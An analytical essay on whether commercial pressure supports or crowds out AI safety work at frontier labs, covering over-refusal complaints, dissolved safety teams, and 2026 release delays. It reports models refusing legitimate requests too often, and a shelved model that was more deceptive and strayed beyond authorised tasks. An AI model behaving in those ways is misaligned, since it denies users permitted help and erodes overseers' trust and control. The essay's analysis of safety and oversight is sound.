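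Wrongful refusals are a harder problem because they annoy paying customers. If a model won't answer a biologist's question about a virus, the biologist will complain or try a competitor, while people who get dangerous help stay quiet. A developer that listened only to its customers would constantly get complaints that its filters were too strict, and hardly any that they were too loose.

Critics complained that the first versions of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models refused legitimate requests too often. Anthropic responded in September 2026 with updated versions that were to intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and about 60% less often on cybersecurity for some users, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

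These cuts do not necessarily make the models less safe. Suppose a filter used to stop 1,000 biology questions, of which 10 were dangerous, and now stops 150. If those 150 still include the 10, the filter has become more accurate. If Anthropic instead raised how suspicious a question must be before the filter stops it, some of the 10 now get through. The percentages are the same in both cases, so customers can't tell which happened, and most have no reason to ask.

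OpenAI, by contrast, warned at about the same time that the safeguards on its Astra model might slow or stop legitimate work by mistaking it for cyber misuse. These two close competitors made opposite choices while seeking many of the same customers and preparing to sell shares. Managers evidently have a good deal of freedom despite customer pressure.

### The case that product work funds alignment research

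Anthropic's strategy depends on commercial work paying for safety work. According to its risk report, one benefit of Anthropic operating as a frontier company is making risk-reducing practices "practical." Sales pay for computing power and salaries. They also give safety researchers access to the most capable models, which outsiders often can't study in the same depth.

Methods also pass between the two kinds of work. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. They were working on a classic alignment problem, how to make systems pursue goals that are hard to write down. The same method later helped turn language models into usable chatbots. More recently, Anthropic's cheaper misuse filter uses a quick first check that examines the model's internal calculations, a technique that interpretability researchers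 have long used. If the company had closed its interpretability team a few years earlier to save money, the filter might have cost more.

Competition for staff may put much of the pressure on AI companies that people hope customers will. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them, and claims that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei says only that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect. Amodei is not a neutral source, but could easily have claimed more for customers, so the modest wording deserves some weight.

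### The case that product work displaces it

Long-horizon research at OpenAI does not appear to have grown automatically with revenue. The company's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. Over roughly the same period, it closed three teams concerned with the long-term effects of advanced AI.

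The best known is the Superalignment team, which was supposed to receive the 20% of computing power. OpenAI created it in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products." In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. In February 2026, it disbanded a small Mission Alignment team, which had mainly explained the company's purpose to staff and the public.

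OpenAI moved many people from the closed teams to other teams and kept publishing alignment research, so the amount of safety work may have fallen much less than the number of teams. The Mission Alignment team also did little technical research. The unfilled computing pledge is stronger evidence than the closures. The team that was promised the computing power reportedly asked for it, but OpenAI used it for products instead, in a period when revenue tripled.

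Anthropic moved staff in the opposite direction in 2026, also while its sales were growing rapidly. Growing revenue can therefore accompany either more long-horizon work or less. Revenue can pay for this work, but managers still have to choose it over work that would sell.

Revenue also pays for some work that makes alignment harder. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company warns in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Spending on alignment could then rise every year and still fall short of what aligning the models requires, like a safeguard budget that grows more slowly than its workload.

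Commercial pressure has already weakened one commitment. Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to stop if its safeguards fell behind. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, describes how the company replaced that commitment in February 2026 with published goals that it grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, had told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." This is reasonable, because one company's pause may achieve little if the rest carry on. But any developer could use the same argument to cut safety work in a bad year.

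### Why safety delayed products in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, frontier AI companies made three decisions that put safety ahead of a product schedule. These decisions are useful to study because each company gave something up, and we can ask who had wanted it to.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

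Customer demand could easily explain this decision. A bank that lets an agent issue refunds of up to $50 cannot use one that looks for ways round the limit. If OpenAI had released the model, the loss of trust might have outweighed the gain in sales. OpenAI also faced lawsuits over earlier products, so its lawyers may have supported the decision. The delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. This fits the idea of a commercial floor quite well, although OpenAI's own standards may have been stricter than customers would have required.

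Anthropic's pause on general releases is harder to credit to customers. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had stopped releasing new advanced models to the public so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Rojas adds that the pause would last until the company's misuse classifiers improved. Customers had complained all summer that Anthropic's models refused too much, and presumably few asked it to withhold better ones. The pause mostly protects potential victims of misuse. Anthropic more likely acted because it feared a public disaster and the laws and lawsuits that would follow.

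Existing models stayed on sale, which limited the cost. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier.

In the third decision, Anthropic postponed a future model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

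By a rough calculation, the delay might cost Anthropic about $2.5 billion in sales. This assumes that a new model arrives six weeks late and would have raised quarterly revenue by $5.4 billion, as much as it grew between the second and third quarters. The true cost could be much lower, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay and expects to make up some of the time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

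No customer contract could have required this delay. Several other motives could have contributed to it:

- **Self-protection.** Stolen weights would give a rival or a hostile government a product that Anthropic had spent heavily to build. A company that cared only about profit would pay something to prevent that.
- **Law and policy.** No American law required a delay. California does require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The November amendment warned that the company might "imminently" reach it, and Anthropic said soon afterwards that it had. Amodei also presented the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the legislation he was proposing.
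- **Reputation.** More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A company that recruits people by promising to be responsible has to worry about both.
- **Conviction.** Amodei and the other founders may simply believe that the risk justifies the cost.

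Anthropic's ownership makes conviction a more plausible motive for safety spending than at an ordinary company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Public shareholders therefore can't force the founders to train faster. Musk had similar freedom at Twitter and used it to cut safety staff, so this structure protects safety spending only as long as the people in charge want to keep funding it.

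Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down, at least a little. Its statements to investors were apparently a poor guide to how much it would give up, which is a reason to be cautious about using the same filing to predict how it would behave in a downturn.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, apparently the same one, and unconfirmed rumours of a breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated over the weekend. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell how much each of these affected the price.

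All three decisions came during a boom. A company with $131 billion on hand can afford to give up $2.5 billion in sales. If revenue had halved while computing bills were still due, the same founders might have started training on time, even with their beliefs unchanged.

### Growing sales without strong evidence of alignment

The best independent assessment of Anthropic's alignment work gives little sign that customers had demanded much of it. On October 20, 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

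METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. If models become more capable and nothing else improves, the main reason for believing them safe will disappear.

Anthropic earned $17.0 billion in the quarter that began in July, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Its customers clearly did not need strong evidence of alignment to buy. That may have been sensible, since a model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe enough to answer questions about bank accounts, and the tests customers cared about concerned wrong answers and leaked data. But it means a developer can be extremely successful without solving the problem that long-horizon alignment research addresses.

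Customers might ask for more as models become more capable, but they would need to know when to start asking. METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A bank reviewing Anthropic as a supplier would have had only the public version.
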